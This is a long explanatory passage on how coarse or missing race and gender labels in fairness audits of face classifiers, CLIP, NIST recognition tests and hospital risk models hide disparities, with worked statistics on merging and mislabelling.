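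The gender classifier trained on FairFace was about equally accurate for White and non-White faces, scoring 94.2% and 94.4% on FairFace's own images and 97.6% and 96.9% on the news photographs. But merging the non-White groups hides large differences among them. On the news photographs, accuracy ranged from 89.1% for Southeast Asian faces to 98.8% for Middle Eastern faces, a range nearly fourteen times the gap between White and non-White faces.

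Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI then used the same split in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). The paper introduced CLIP, a model that matches images with text, so that a user can build a classifier by typing in the categories. They compared CLIP with the FairFace model on White and non-White faces, and reported the scores that Kärkkäinen and Joo had published for the FairFace model. A footnote acknowledges that using two groups instead of finer ones is a problem for the comparison. Radford and colleagues also stress that they used FairFace's categories to allow comparison with earlier work and did not mean to endorse them.

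They published results by all seven races for their other models, which makes it possible to see what the split concealed. One of these models was a gender classifier built on a network that had learned from Instagram pictures:

| Group | Gender accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| White | 93.2 |
| Non-White, merged | 93.9 |
| Black | 91.3 |
| Southeast Asian | 93.4 |
| East Asian | 93.9 |
| Latino | 94.0 |
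| Indian | 95.6 |
| Middle Eastern | 95.6 |

The classifier performed worst on Black faces, but better results for the other five non-White groups offset this, so it appears slightly worse on White faces in the two-way comparison. The split was less misleading for CLIP itself. When CLIP worked from typed categories alone, it was less accurate on White faces (95.9%) than on non-White faces (97.2%), and White faces also had the lowest accuracy of the seven races.

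Merging would have hidden much more in another test by Radford and colleagues, who gave CLIP 10,000 FairFace images and added offensive options to the list of categories, including "gorilla", "animal" and "criminal". CLIP put 14.4% of Black faces, 7.6% of Indian faces and 5.5% of White faces in a non-human category. The share was below 4% for Latino, Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian faces, and zero for East Asian faces. The average over the six non-White groups is 4.9%, or 5.1% if each group is weighted by its number of FairFace test images. A White/non-White table would have shown non-White faces receiving non-human labels slightly less often than White faces, hiding the most serious result, the 14.4% rate for Black faces.

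Merging groups can also produce an average that matches none of their individual rates. CLIP applied crime-related labels to 24.4% of Indian faces, 4.4% of Southeast Asian faces and 1.3% of East Asian faces. A single category covering all three in equal numbers would have a rate of 10%.

*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) reports the same results and draws attention to the list of categories the model can choose from. When the researchers added "child" to the list, the share of 10-to-19-year-olds whom CLIP placed in a crime-related or non-human category fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. A measured disparity can thus depend on the categories offered to the model as well as on the groups auditors use to sort its errors.

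Recent audits still merge FairFace's race categories. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a study of AI-generated faces, reduces the seven categories to four and finds that a FairFace classifier assigns the broader labels correctly for about 90% of real faces in a test set.

### How much merging hid in hospital data

The examples so far show that merging can hide a disparity. To learn how often it does, researchers need many groups with both a coarse and a fine label. The most thorough study of this kind comes from medicine. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) uses records of 418,000 visits to a Boston hospital's emergency department. Patients had reported their own race, either as a broad category such as "Asian" or as a narrower one such as "Asian - Chinese". This gave 26 fine groups within four coarse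 ones: Asian, Black, White and Hispanic/Latino.

Movva and colleagues trained models to predict three outcomes: whether the hospital would admit a patient, whether the patient would die or need intensive care, and whether a discharged patient would return within three days. They scored each model on four measures and tested whether any fine group differed from its coarse group by more than chance would explain. At least one fine group differed in 34 of the 48 combinations of outcome, measure and coarse group. For all three outcomes, predictions were less accurate for Brazilian patients, who are classed as White in the hospital's scheme, than for White patients as a whole.

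To compare the variation within the coarse groups with the variation between them, they calculated two figures for each measure: the standard deviation across the four coarse groups, and the average standard deviation across the fine groups within each coarse group. The variation within groups, which an audit limited to the four coarse groups would have missed, was larger in 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, and in some it was more than twice as large.

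Small groups give noisy results, which could inflate the variation within coarse groups. Movva and colleagues checked for this by shrinking the coarse groups, on average, to the size of the fine ones and recalculating. The same nine comparisons came out the same way.

The calculation weights every group equally, so the 250 Cuban patients count as much as the 4,169 Puerto Rican patients. The result therefore describes differences between groups, not the share of patients the models served badly. About 80% of the patients had given only a coarse category. Movva and colleagues grouped these patients by coarse category and treated each group as another fine group. The data come from one hospital, and the pattern might differ elsewhere.

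Part of the explanation may not apply to face classifiers. The fine groups differed in how often each outcome occurred, and three of the four measures tended to vary with that frequency. The tables for gender classifiers above mostly report men and women separately, so gaps in those results can't come from two races having different proportions of women. Other causes in the hospital data have closer parallels in photographs. Patients' symptoms and medical histories differed between fine groups, as faces and photographic conditions may. The number of patients in a group had no significant relationship with performance for two of the three outcomes.

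The averaging rule also does not apply to two of the four measures, because they summarize how well a model ranks patients by risk and are not simple proportions. One is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. Merging two groups adds pairs with one patient from each group, which neither group's own figure includes, so the merged value can be higher or lower than both groups' values. The same can happen with the other measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. Accuracy, error rates, false positive rates and false negative rates are simple proportions, so their merged values always lie between the two groups' values.

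The average for a merged group can be far from the averages of its subgroups. *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices* (Le, Angell and colleagues, 2025) estimated test scores for 19 Asian subgroups in US university physics courses. After the course, the subgroups' average scores spanned 15.4 percentage points, and the single Asian average differed from them by 4.0 points on average. It was reasonably close to most subgroups' averages but far from the highest and lowest. The study measured students' scores rather than a classifier's errors, but merging groups averages both in the same way.

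### Merged groups in training

Merging groups has the same effect when developers use the labels to correct disparities. Group DRO, one of the methods that Aslam and colleagues tested, repeatedly measures a model's loss, a score for how wrong its predictions are, in each group. It then gives more weight in training to the groups with the highest loss. If East and Southeast Asian faces share a label, the method uses only their average loss. Training can lower that average by improving the model on East Asian faces alone, particularly if they are the majority, without improving it on Southeast Asian faces.

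*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) observes that most research on finer groups has focused on finding disparities and has not examined how the choice of groups affects attempts to reduce them. Aslam and colleagues use the same fine groups before and after each correction to check whether the groups that did worst have improved. In their experiments, some of the largest gaps shrank, but no method removed them consistently across datasets and models.

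## What can an audit say about people who have no category?

When a dataset merges two groups, their joint result limits what each group's result can be. For example, given IBM's merged result for Asian women, its accuracy for Southeast Asian women had to be at least 75.1%. If FairFace had left Southeast Asian women out, IBM's accuracy for them could have been anything from zero to 100%.

These limits are loose for small groups. If a group supplies 1% of the images in a merged category, a classifier could be wrong on every one of them while the category's error rate is only 1%. Someone can still relabel the group's images and count the errors again, which isn't possible if the test set omits the group.

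An audit that omits some groups may also understate the largest disparity among everyone who uses the system. Adding a group can widen the gap between the best and worst groups or leave it unchanged, but cannot narrow it.

### How people end up without a category

FairFace has no category for Native Americans or Pacific Islanders. Kärkkäinen and Joo dropped both categories because they found very few examples. If any of these faces remained among the photographs, workers had to give them one of the seven other labels. An auditor doesn't know how many people were labeled this way, and so cannot calculate even the loose limits above.

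A written rule can do the same on a larger scale. US police photographs carry race codes from an FBI standard. NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), an annex to its demographic study, reproduces that standard. The code for Asians also covers Samoans, other Polynesians and "any other Pacific Islander". The code for White people covers Mexicans, Puerto Ricans, Cubans, and Central and South Americans "regardless of race", so an Indigenous person from Mexico would count as White.

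People of mixed ancestry may belong to two of the available categories, but the FBI standard, UTKFace and FairFace all allow only one. If FairFace's workers are equally likely to call a face Black or White, chance decides the face's first label.

Sorting people who have no category into existing ones can hide a problem completely. In an invented example, a classifier is wrong on 20% of faces of people with one Black and one White parent and 5% of all other faces. The test set has 1,000 faces labelled Black and 1,000 labelled White, and each group includes 50 people with one Black and one White parent. Both groups then have an error rate of 5.75%, so the audit shows no disparity.

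Auditors can also drop people whose labels are missing or unclear. The FBI standard has a code for people "of indeterminable race". NIST kept only photographs with one of the four other race codes and a male or female label, which removed about 760,000 of 12.3 million people, or 6%. Most of the excluded photographs had no race label, so the figure is not an estimate of how many people fit none of the categories.

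### What a score for "Other" means

Many label schemes put everyone outside their named groups into a category called "Other". AICIP gives examples of who belongs in UTKFace's "Other" category (Hispanic, Latino and Middle Eastern people) but no rule, so it is unclear where a Native American or a person of mixed ancestry belongs. UTKFace also has no finer labels that would let a user separate these groups later.

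Khazaie and colleagues inherited this category when they built FairLens from UTKFace images. In part of the benchmark, vision-language models answer open-ended questions about a face, such as what concerns a recruiter might have about the person. A second language model then flags answers that show bias based on appearance. The table gives the percentage of flagged answers, averaged over eight models.

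| Domain | White | Black | Asian | Indian | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 18.4 | 15.4 | 15.6 | 17.2 | 17.4 |
| Legal | 13.1 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 13.1 | 12.7 |
| Healthcare | 6.9 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 6.7 |

"Other" never has the highest or lowest rate, but the category combines several groups, and their average can fall in the middle even when none of their individual rates does. If a quarter of the hiring answers for "Other" concerned Middle Eastern faces, for example, the rate for those faces could be anywhere from zero to about 70% and still be consistent with the category's average of 17.4%.

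A bad score for "Other" would be more informative than a good one. If the category had an error rate of 40%, at least one group inside it would have an error rate of 40% or more, and the auditors would have a reason to find out which. A good score does not rule out a bad result for any particular group.

Another problem is that only 83 of the 1,505 images are in "Other". On the ten healthcare questions, 8.8% of the model CogVLM's answers about "Other" faces were flagged, compared with 8.1% for White faces. Even if all 830 answers about "Other" faces were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.9 percentage points, more than twice the difference. Answers about the same photograph probably resemble one another, so the true margin is probably wider. Khazaie and colleagues list the lack of confidence intervals among their study's limitations and warn against reading the race results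 as a stable ranking.

FairLens uses a tenth of the eligible UTKFace images, sampled in proportion to race, so there should be about 830 eligible "Other" faces. Using all of them would cut the margin of error to about a third of its current size, but the result would still be an average over an unknown mixture of groups. The FairLens questions can be used with any labelled set of faces, so a dataset with finer categories could replace UTKFace.

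### American Indians in US police photographs

A system can work worst for a group that the labels omit. The clearest evidence comes from face recognition, where NIST had a label for a group that most face datasets omit.

Grother and colleagues (2019) tested 126 recognition algorithms on pairs of police photographs. They set each algorithm's threshold so that one in 10,000 comparisons between different White men gave a false match. They then kept that threshold and ran 3 million comparisons for each combination of two sexes and four races.

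American Indians had the highest false match rates. With one algorithm, Imperial-002, the rate for American Indian women was 0.68%, 68 times the rate for White men. The rate for American Indian men was 47 times the rate for White men. Asian and Black women also had elevated rates, by roughly a factor of ten. Without the American Indian code, the study would have reported a much smaller maximum disparity.

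Grother and colleagues did not know why the increase was so large. They considered whether some people appeared in the database under two identities, which would make correct matches look false. They discounted this because fingerprints supported the identity records. They did not try to relate recognition errors to skin tone or other facial features.

The order of the groups varied with sex and algorithm, and American Indians did not have the worst results on every test. For searches of a database of 1.6 million police photographs, NIST highlighted higher false positive rates for African American women, but some of the most accurate search algorithms had no such disparity.

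The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* objects that risks can be small even when ratios are large. The trade group counted only four of 116 algorithms with a false match rate above 1% for any race or sex in the police photographs. This is compatible with NIST's result, since 0.68% is below 1%.

A false match rate of 0.68% matters more as the number of comparisons grows. Suppose a system compares a photograph of one American Indian woman with photographs of 100 others, at the same threshold and with independent errors. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.0068)¹⁰⁰, or about 49%. At the rate for White men, it would be 1%. This is an illustration, not a forecast for a real system, because operators can use a stricter threshold for searches and not every search algorithm makes separate comparisons.

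The result depended on a label that NIST had not always used. In July 2019, five months before the study appeared, NIST (2019) broke down accuracy on the same police database for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. American Indians supplied only 0.7% of the photographs, a share that is easy to overlook, but in a collection of 27 million that is about 190,000 pictures, which is plenty for a test.

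### NIST's current groups

NIST has since renamed its programme the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), and its main demographic tables for one-to-one comparison no longer use the police race codes. *FRTE Demographics* reports false match rates for five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. That makes 50 groups, compared with eight for the police photographs, but American Indians and Pacific Islanders are not among them. The table also gives the ratio between the highest and lowest rates, which therefore leaves out the group that had the highest rates in 2019.

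NIST also breaks down its search test results by sex and region of birth. Singal reported in September 2026 that disparities remained in the latest one-to-one results (*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*). If those results improved, a buyer still could not tell from them whether the problem with American Indian faces had improved too.

Region of birth suits systems that check travellers, and it is a recorded fact, whereas a race code may depend on a police officer's judgement. For the 2019 study, Grother and colleagues chose 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration, where country of birth could reasonably stand in for race. But country of birth does not distinguish Indigenous people from a larger population in the same country, so a Maya woman born in Mexico is counted with everyone else born there. None of the 24 countries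 was in South America or Oceania, so the results do not cover people born in Peru, Australia or New Zealand, whether or not they are Indigenous.

### From recognition to classification

These false match rates do not measure how often a gender classifier would misclassify American Indian women, since a recognition system may confuse two faces that are both easy to classify as female. Measuring that directly requires testing a classifier on data that labels American Indians as a group.

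The NIST study is still relevant to classifiers because it shows that results for the usual groups are a poor guide to results for a missing group. Nobody could have worked out the 68-fold increase from the rates for White, Black and Asian people.

Classifiers may also be especially prone to errors on omitted groups. NIST lists under-representation in training images as a possible cause of high false match rates. Developers of classifiers also train on collected photographs, often from the web. A group too rare in such sources for a test set to include is probably rare in the training images too, so classifiers have likely had the least chance to learn from the people an audit leaves out. This is an inference, since the NIST study did not test classifiers.

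### Were there too few images?

Kärkkäinen and Joo's explanation for dropping two categories is plausible. Suppose one in 1,000 faces in their Flickr collection showed a Pacific Islander. Their first random sample of 7,125 faces would have contained about seven. Their test of commercial services used 534 faces from each combination of race and gender. To find 534 Pacific Islander faces, they would have had to label 534,000 faces, which is 1.6 million judgements with three workers per face.

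The shortage is a stronger reason to leave a group out of a balanced training set than out of an audit. An audit can use far fewer images than the 15,500 or so per race that FairFace has on average. If a classifier's error rate for a group is 10%, a random sample of 534 images measures it to within about 2.5 percentage points, and 100 images to within about 6. A hundred images of each group would have been enough to detect the gap that Gender Shades found between IBM's results for darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

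An audit needs roughly 1,900 images of each group to distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 12%, and twice as many to report results for women and men separately. But dataset makers could still include a group with fewer images in the test set and leave it out of training. Readers would learn more from an error rate with a wide margin of error than from no result for that group.

Finding even a few hundred images takes deliberate searching. If one in 20 faces in photographs from selected places belonged to the group, finding 534 would mean labelling about 10,700 faces. FairFace's collection became less likely to include Native Americans when it stopped drawing on photographs from the United States. Searching the web for a group's name would be quicker, but Kärkkäinen and Joo warn that such searches may return only stereotypical faces or celebrities. Parliamentary portraits, which Buolamwini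 and Gebru used, could supply some Pacific Islander faces from Samoa, Tonga and Fiji, though not many.

Labelling is also difficult because the FBI's definition of an American Indian includes people who maintain "cultural identification through tribal affiliation or community recognition", which a stranger can't see in a photograph. To build a reliable collection, researchers would have to ask people about themselves and get their consent to use the pictures, which costs more than paying workers to label images from Flickr. NIST already has labelled police photographs and runs developers' software on them itself, so it could test classifiers without releasing the pictures. But the people in them were photographed during an arrest, and the test would measure performance only on posed, front-facing portraits.

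Kärkkäinen and Joo describe the absence of Southeast Asian and Middle Eastern faces from earlier datasets as "a strong form of discrimination". They apply this judgment to "major race groups", a standard that depends on a group's size. Errors on a smaller group change overall accuracy less, but a wrong result affects a member of that group no less than anyone else.

### Stating who is missing

An audit that cannot include a group can still report the omission. It should name the groups known to be absent, list the groups that the labelling rules place in another category, and give the number of images dropped for missing or disputed labels. If it uses "Other", it should describe who is in that category and in what proportions. NIST's annex does much of this for the police photographs by publishing the definition of each race code, the share of images with that code, and the number of people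 who remain after exclusions.

Auditors can also calculate how much the omission could change the overall result. If the covered groups have an average error rate e, weighted by their share of the covered users, and uncovered groups make up a share u of all users, the overall error rate must lie between

(1 − u)e and (1 − u)e + u

If an audit finds a 6% error rate for the groups it covers, and 3% of users belong to none of those groups, the overall error rate is between 5.8% and 8.8%. That range is narrow enough for a vendor to make a useful statement about its users as a whole, but the error rate for the 3% left out could still be anything from zero to 100%.

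## Does the same race label mean the same thing in different datasets?

Datasets that use the same race names label most faces the same way, but they often label particular people and some whole ethnic groups differently. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, measured this by training one race classifier on each of four datasets and running all four on the same faces. Each classifier learns roughly how the makers of its dataset assigned labels, so if two classifiers put a face in different categories, the makers of the two datasets might have done so too.

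The four datasets were FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW, a collection of 9,906 faces with one photograph per person. Khan and Fu used four categories: White, Black, Asian and South Asian, which some of the datasets call Indian. They merged FairFace's East Asian and Southeast Asian faces. They list 71,781 FairFace images, so they seem to have left out its Latino and Middle Eastern faces, which fit none of the four categories.

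They cropped and aligned every face in the same way, started each classifier from the same pretrained network, and trained it on 80% of its dataset. The table shows the percentage of faces for which each classifier's output matched the race label. Guessing would match about 25%.

| Trained on | Tested on BFW | Tested on FairFace | Tested on LAOFIW | Tested on RFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3 | 64.1 | 71.4 | 81.1 |
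| FairFace | 77.9 | 85.7 | 78.2 | 87.0 |
| LAOFIW | 83.0 | 64.4 | 80.9 | 82.0 |
| RFW | 89.5 | 74.8 | 78.1 | 93.0 |

Khan and Fu compare each classifier's score on its own dataset with its average on the other three. The BFW classifier's score falls the most, from 90.3% to 72.2%. But its score on BFW may be inflated, because BFW has 25 photographs of each of 800 people, and a classifier trained on some photographs of a person can more easily classify the rest.

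Comparing classifiers on the same faces avoids some of this problem. On BFW faces, the RFW classifier scored almost as high as BFW's own. On LAOFIW faces, the FairFace and RFW classifiers came within three points of LAOFIW's own. The large differences were on FairFace faces, where the other three classifiers scored 11 to 22 points below FairFace's own. FairFace's Flickr photographs probably include more atypical faces than the celebrity pictures in BFW and RFW.

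### Conflicting rules or missing faces?

Two classifiers can disagree even if the people who labelled their training images followed the same rules. Each dataset has a few thousand or tens of thousands of faces to represent billions of people, so a classifier's training images may not include a face like the one it has to label.

To test this explanation, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts and trained a new classifier on each part. For BFW and RFW, they kept all of a person's photos in the same part. They measured how well the three classifiers from each dataset agreed on faces from a different dataset. If small samples were the main cause of disagreement, these classifiers should have agreed less than the original four, since each had a third as much data.

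They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa. Write P for the share of pairs of classifiers that agree, averaged over all faces, and Pₑ for the share that would agree by chance. Then

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

| Faces being labelled | Four classifiers, one per dataset | Three classifiers from one dataset (average) |
|---|---|---|
| BFW | 0.673 | 0.716 |
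| FairFace | 0.549 | 0.596 |
| LAOFIW | 0.709 | 0.776 |
| RFW | 0.727 | 0.746 |

Classifiers trained on parts of the same dataset agreed with each other more than the original four did, even though each had less training data. LAOFIW was the exception: its three classifiers, each trained on about 3,300 faces, agreed less than the original four on every set of faces. Khan and Fu conclude that each dataset is mostly consistent internally, but that the labelling rules conflict between datasets.

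The test makes sample size an unlikely main cause, but it does not fully separate conflicting labeling rules from missing faces. The three parts come from one dataset, so they share its gaps as well as its rules. If BFW has no Ethiopians, the classifiers trained on its three parts may all make the same guess about an Ethiopian face. They would then agree with one another and disagree with a classifier trained on a dataset that includes Ethiopians, even if both datasets' makers would have given that face the same label. A cleaner test would be to have one group of annotators relabel samples from all four datasets, then compare the new labels with the existing ones.

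### Agreement by race and ethnic group

Khan and Fu also calculated how well the four original classifiers agreed on the faces in each category. The values are Fleiss' kappa.

| Label | BFW | FairFace | LAOFIW | RFW | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Asian | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| South Asian | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.645 |
| White | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.615 |

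If chance agreement is 25%, as it is for four equally common categories, a kappa of 0.78 means that two classifiers agree on about 84% of faces, and 0.615 means about 71%. The ranking of categories by agreement varies between datasets. Agreement is lowest on White faces in BFW and FairFace, but in LAOFIW it is almost as high on White faces as on Black faces.

The disagreements were concentrated on particular people rather than spread over a few pictures of everyone. Khan and Fu could see this because BFW and RFW have several photographs of each person. In every category, the classifiers labelled many people consistently and a substantial number inconsistently. Adding more photographs of the people they labelled inconsistently would not make those people's race labels certain.

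Khan and Fu collected 298 photographs of eight ethnic groups to find out who these people might be. They chose two groups from places far apart for each race category. The photographs came from lists of public figures, festival pictures and the work of travel photographers. The table gives the classifiers' agreement and the number of faces.

| Category suggested by geography | More agreement | Less agreement |
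|---|---|---|
| Asian | Korean: 0.96 (34 faces) | Filipino: 0.47 (32) |
| White | Icelandic: 0.94 (27) | Sardinian: 0.49 (36) |
| Black | Gambian: 0.89 (46) | Ethiopian: 0.58 (49) |
| South Asian | Bengali: 0.70 (47) | Balochi: 0.35 (27) |

With samples this small, the margin of error on the lower values is roughly 0.15 to 0.2, and more if several faces came from the same festival or photographer. The differences within each row are larger than that, but the order of Filipinos, Sardinians and Ethiopians could easily change with new photographs.

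### Do the labels encode stereotypes?

Khan and Fu argue that the datasets' race categories rest partly on stereotypes. On this view, the classifiers agree about Black faces because all four datasets contain a narrow range of them, and agree less about Ethiopians, whose faces do not match the shared stereotype.

The methods researchers used to choose people for BFW and RFW support this, since both favoured typical faces. High agreement on a category may therefore mean that dataset makers left out faces that were hard to classify, and auditors who use the category will learn little about people who look less typical.

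But other explanations fit the same results. Khan and Fu note that most of the African diaspora in the United States has West or Central African ancestry, so datasets drawn from American pictures may contain few East Africans. A shortage of East Africans in the photographs could produce these results even if annotators did not have a narrow idea of who is Black.

The choice of four categories may also matter. The Baloch live mainly in Pakistan, Iran and Afghanistan, close to the Middle East, and the classifiers had no Middle Eastern category. They had to label a Balochi face South Asian, White, Black or Asian, so some disagreement is likely even without stereotypes.

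Finally, human appearance varies gradually, so any set of separate categories will have people near the boundaries. For this reason, *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) treats ethnicity in face recognition datasets as a continuous spectrum, and shows examples of people who could belong to more than one of four groups. Boundary cases can explain why agreement is lower for some groups, but not why a dataset would leave those groups out.

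Khan and Fu's results show that agreement between classifiers depends heavily on ethnic group. To show that stereotypes are the cause, researchers would need to know which ethnic groups the datasets contain and how annotators label faces from the groups on which classifiers disagree.

### Perceived and self-reported race

These comparisons are all between sets of assigned labels, so they don't show how the people in the photographs describe themselves. Several studies outside computer vision have compared the race observers assign to people with the race those people report.

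The table gives the percentage of each self-reported racial group that observers identified correctly in three studies. Porter, Liebler and Noon (*An outside view*, 2015) linked the 2000 and 2010 US censuses to find 3.7 million people whose race was reported by their own household in one census and by an outsider, usually a neighbour or building manager, in the other. Sohn, Zhang and colleagues (*Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards*, 2006) compared the race that hospital staff had recorded for nearly a million US veterans with the race the veterans later reported. Schmid, Witkower and colleagues (*Registered report*, 2022) showed volunteers photographs of 32 people who had stated their own race.

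| Self-reported group | Porter and colleagues: neighbours and others | Sohn and colleagues: hospital staff | Schmid and colleagues: raters of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 98 | 98 | 91 |
| Black | 94 | 94 | 89 |
| Asian | 88 | 35 (includes Pacific Islanders) | 80 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 86 | 86 | 60 |
| American Indian | 62 | 32 | not tested |

The raters of photographs did the task most like a face dataset annotator's. The outsiders in the census had far more information, since they all knew the person's name, but they still failed to identify more than a third of American Indians. Some of the census mismatches may come from households that changed their own answer over the decade.

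Observers are worst at identifying the race of people with mixed ancestry. In the census data, observers described 36% of people with Black and White ancestry as multiracial, 35% as Black and 23% as White. They described only 8% of people with American Indian and White ancestry as multiracial and 78% as White. *Do You See What I Am?*, a 2010 study by Melissa Herman, found that observers classified close to half of multiracial adolescents as one race.

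Observers can also agree with one another about a person's race and still differ from how that person identifies. *Inter-Observer Agreement on Subjects' Race and Race-Informative Characteristics* reports that when one observer judged someone Native American, a second observer agreed 75% of the time. Among the veterans, staff recorded 58% of self-identified American Indians as White. If two annotators both make that mistake, a majority rule like FairFace's will accept it.

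Race labels can also depend on who assigns them. Lakshmi, Wittenbrink and colleagues (2021), in *The India Face Set*, showed the same standardized portraits to about 900 White Americans and 900 Indians on Mechanical Turk, which FairFace also used. The Americans identified 45% of the Indian faces as Indian, while the Indians identified 80%. The pattern reversed for White American faces, which the Americans identified 85% of the time and the Indians 59%. Two datasets with the same label scheme and instructions could therefore have different labels for the same faces if their annotators live in different countries.

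Herman, by contrast, found that observers' own backgrounds made no difference to how often their judgement matched the person's own. The observers were students looking at yearbook photographs, and their experience of other groups probably varied less than that of people in India and the United States. People who live among a group may still fail to recognise its members. *Error and bias in race and ethnicity descriptions in medical examiner records* reports that in New Mexico, where nearly half the population is Hispanic, death investigators recorded as non-Hispanic about a quarter of the people whose families called them Hispanic.

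Self-reported race can also vary. Lu, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research*, cite an analysis in which 6.1% of US census respondents, about 9.8 million people, gave a different race in 2010 than in 2000. In a survey of adolescents, 12% gave a different race at home than at school.

### Which label does an audit need?

Lu and colleagues recommend using self-reported race wherever possible, but say that observers' judgements can be informative in research on discrimination. Porter and colleagues think that most discrimination probably follows from what outsiders assume about a person's race. For example, a shop guard who follows a customer usually doesn't know what race the customer would report.

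A face classifier uses only a person's appearance. If it fails on faces with certain features, perceived race labels may group people by those features better than self-reported labels do. Perceived labels suit an audit of whether people who look Black to others get worse results.

Other questions require self-reported race. A government agency that wants to know whether its software works for American Indian citizens has to include those whom strangers take for White, because errors on their faces are part of the burden on the group. With perceived labels, most of those errors could be counted in the White total. Auditors also need self-reports if they want to weight their results with census figures, which come mostly from households' own answers.

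Self-reported and perceived race labels can give different results for the same classifier without either audit being wrong. Auditors can compare the two using the multiracial expansion of the *Chicago Face Database*, which lists people's self-reported race and ancestry alongside raters' perceptions. Its portraits have uniform lighting and backgrounds, though, so a classifier will probably make fewer errors on them than on everyday photographs.

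### How mislabelling shrinks a gap

Once auditors have decided which label they want, they can work out what happens if some of the labels are wrong. Suppose a classifier's true error rates are e₁ for group 1 and e₂ for group 2. A share p of the people labelled as group 1 really belong to group 2, and a share q of those labelled as group 2 really belong to group 1. If the mislabelled people have the same error rate as the rest of their true group, the audit will measure

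labelled group 1: (1 − p)e₁ + p·e₂

labelled group 2: q·e₁ + (1 − q)e₂

Subtracting one from the other gives

observed gap = (1 − p − q)(e₁ − e₂)

If 20% of each labelled group belongs to the other, the audit will show 60% of the true gap. For example, true error rates of 15% and 5% would appear as 13% and 7%, so a gap of 10 percentage points would look like 6. If the mislabelled shares of the two groups add up to 100%, the measured gap disappears, because both labelled groups then contain the same mixture of people.

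Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, prove the same relationship for a general class of fairness measures and apply it to training. With 20% mislabelling each way, a developer who wants to keep the true gap below 5 points has to keep the measured gap below 3.

Because p and q are shares of the labelled groups, small groups are especially vulnerable to mislabelling. In Sohn and colleagues' data, hospital staff had recorded 937 self-identified White veterans as American Indian. That is only about one in 780 of the White veterans, but staff had correctly recorded just 1,100 American Indians. Among people who described themselves as one or the other, p is therefore 937/2,037, or 46%. The value of q is only 0.3%, because the 2,013 American Indians recorded as White are few compared with the more than 700,000 White veterans. An audit using the staff's labels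 would find about 54% of the true gap between American Indian and White patients, compared with 94% of the gap between Black and White patients.

With these labels, a 10-point gap would look like 9.4 points for Black patients and 5.4 points for American Indians. An auditor might conclude that the system treats American Indians much better than Black people, when the labels are just less accurate for American Indians. Comparisons between datasets have the same problem. If a vendor's gap falls from 9 points on one dataset to 6 on another, the system may have improved, or the second dataset may have more wrong labels.

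Auditors who know p and q can divide the observed gap by (1 − p − q) to recover the true one. They could estimate p and q by asking a sample of people in the dataset to describe themselves, although this is rarely practical for photographs from the web. The correction also widens the margin of error, so with 20% mislabelling each way, a margin of 2.5 points becomes 4.2.

### When errors and mislabelling are related

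The formula assumes that the classifier has the same error rate on mislabelled people as on the rest of their true group. This is doubtful for faces, because annotators and classifiers both respond to appearance. When the assumption fails, the observed gap can be too small, too large or in the wrong direction.

In an invented example, two self-reported groups have 1,000 people each, and annotators label 200 people from each group as members of the other. The classifier's errors depend only on how people look to annotators, and it is wrong on 15% of the faces labelled group 1 and 5% of those labelled group 2. The gap in error rates is larger between the annotator-labelled groups (10 points) than between the self-reported groups (6 points, from error rates of 13% and 7%).

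In another invented case, the classifier does worse on atypical members of group 1. Each group has 1,000 people, and annotators mislabel 200 from each as the other group. The classifier is wrong on 10% of the group 1 members who are labeled correctly and 35% of those who are mislabeled, so the group's true error rate is 15%. It is wrong on 5% of group 2, however they are labeled. An audit that uses the annotators' labels counts 70 of group 1's errors under group 2 and 10 of group 2's errors under group 1. It reports error rates of 9% for group 1 and 11% for group 2, so group 1 appears to get slightly better results even though its true error rate is three times as high.

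Khan and Fu's experiments suggest that cases like these are possible, because disagreements about race are concentrated among particular people and ethnic groups. They did not measure whether gender classifiers also make more errors on those people. Auditors could check this using photographs labeled with both perceived and self-reported race, by comparing a classifier's error rate when the two labels match with its error rate when they differ.

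## What does a male/female label keep an audit from seeing?

A male/female label hides transgender and non-binary people in different ways. Non-binary people do not identify simply as men or as women, so a classifier with two outputs is wrong about all of them, whatever their photographs look like. A test set with two labels can't record this error, because each non-binary person in it is labelled male or female, and an output that matches the label counts as correct.

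Transgender men and women have a gender that differs from the sex recorded at their birth. A classifier with only male and female outputs can classify them correctly, and a test set may well include them. But male/female labels don't identify them as transgender, so an audit counts their results only in the averages for men and women.

A third gender label in the test set would let auditors count a classifier's errors on non-binary people, but the classifier would keep making those errors until it also had a third output. A label for transgender people would only let auditors count that group's errors separately, without changing the classifier's possible outputs or the correct answers.

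### A test with self-described gender

To measure what most test sets hide, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) first examined ten commercial image-analysis services in *How Computers See Gender*. Eight had a gender classifier, each with two outputs. Seven used "male" and "female" or their initials. The eighth, from the US startup Clarifai, used "masculine" and "feminine" and called the attribute "gender appearance".

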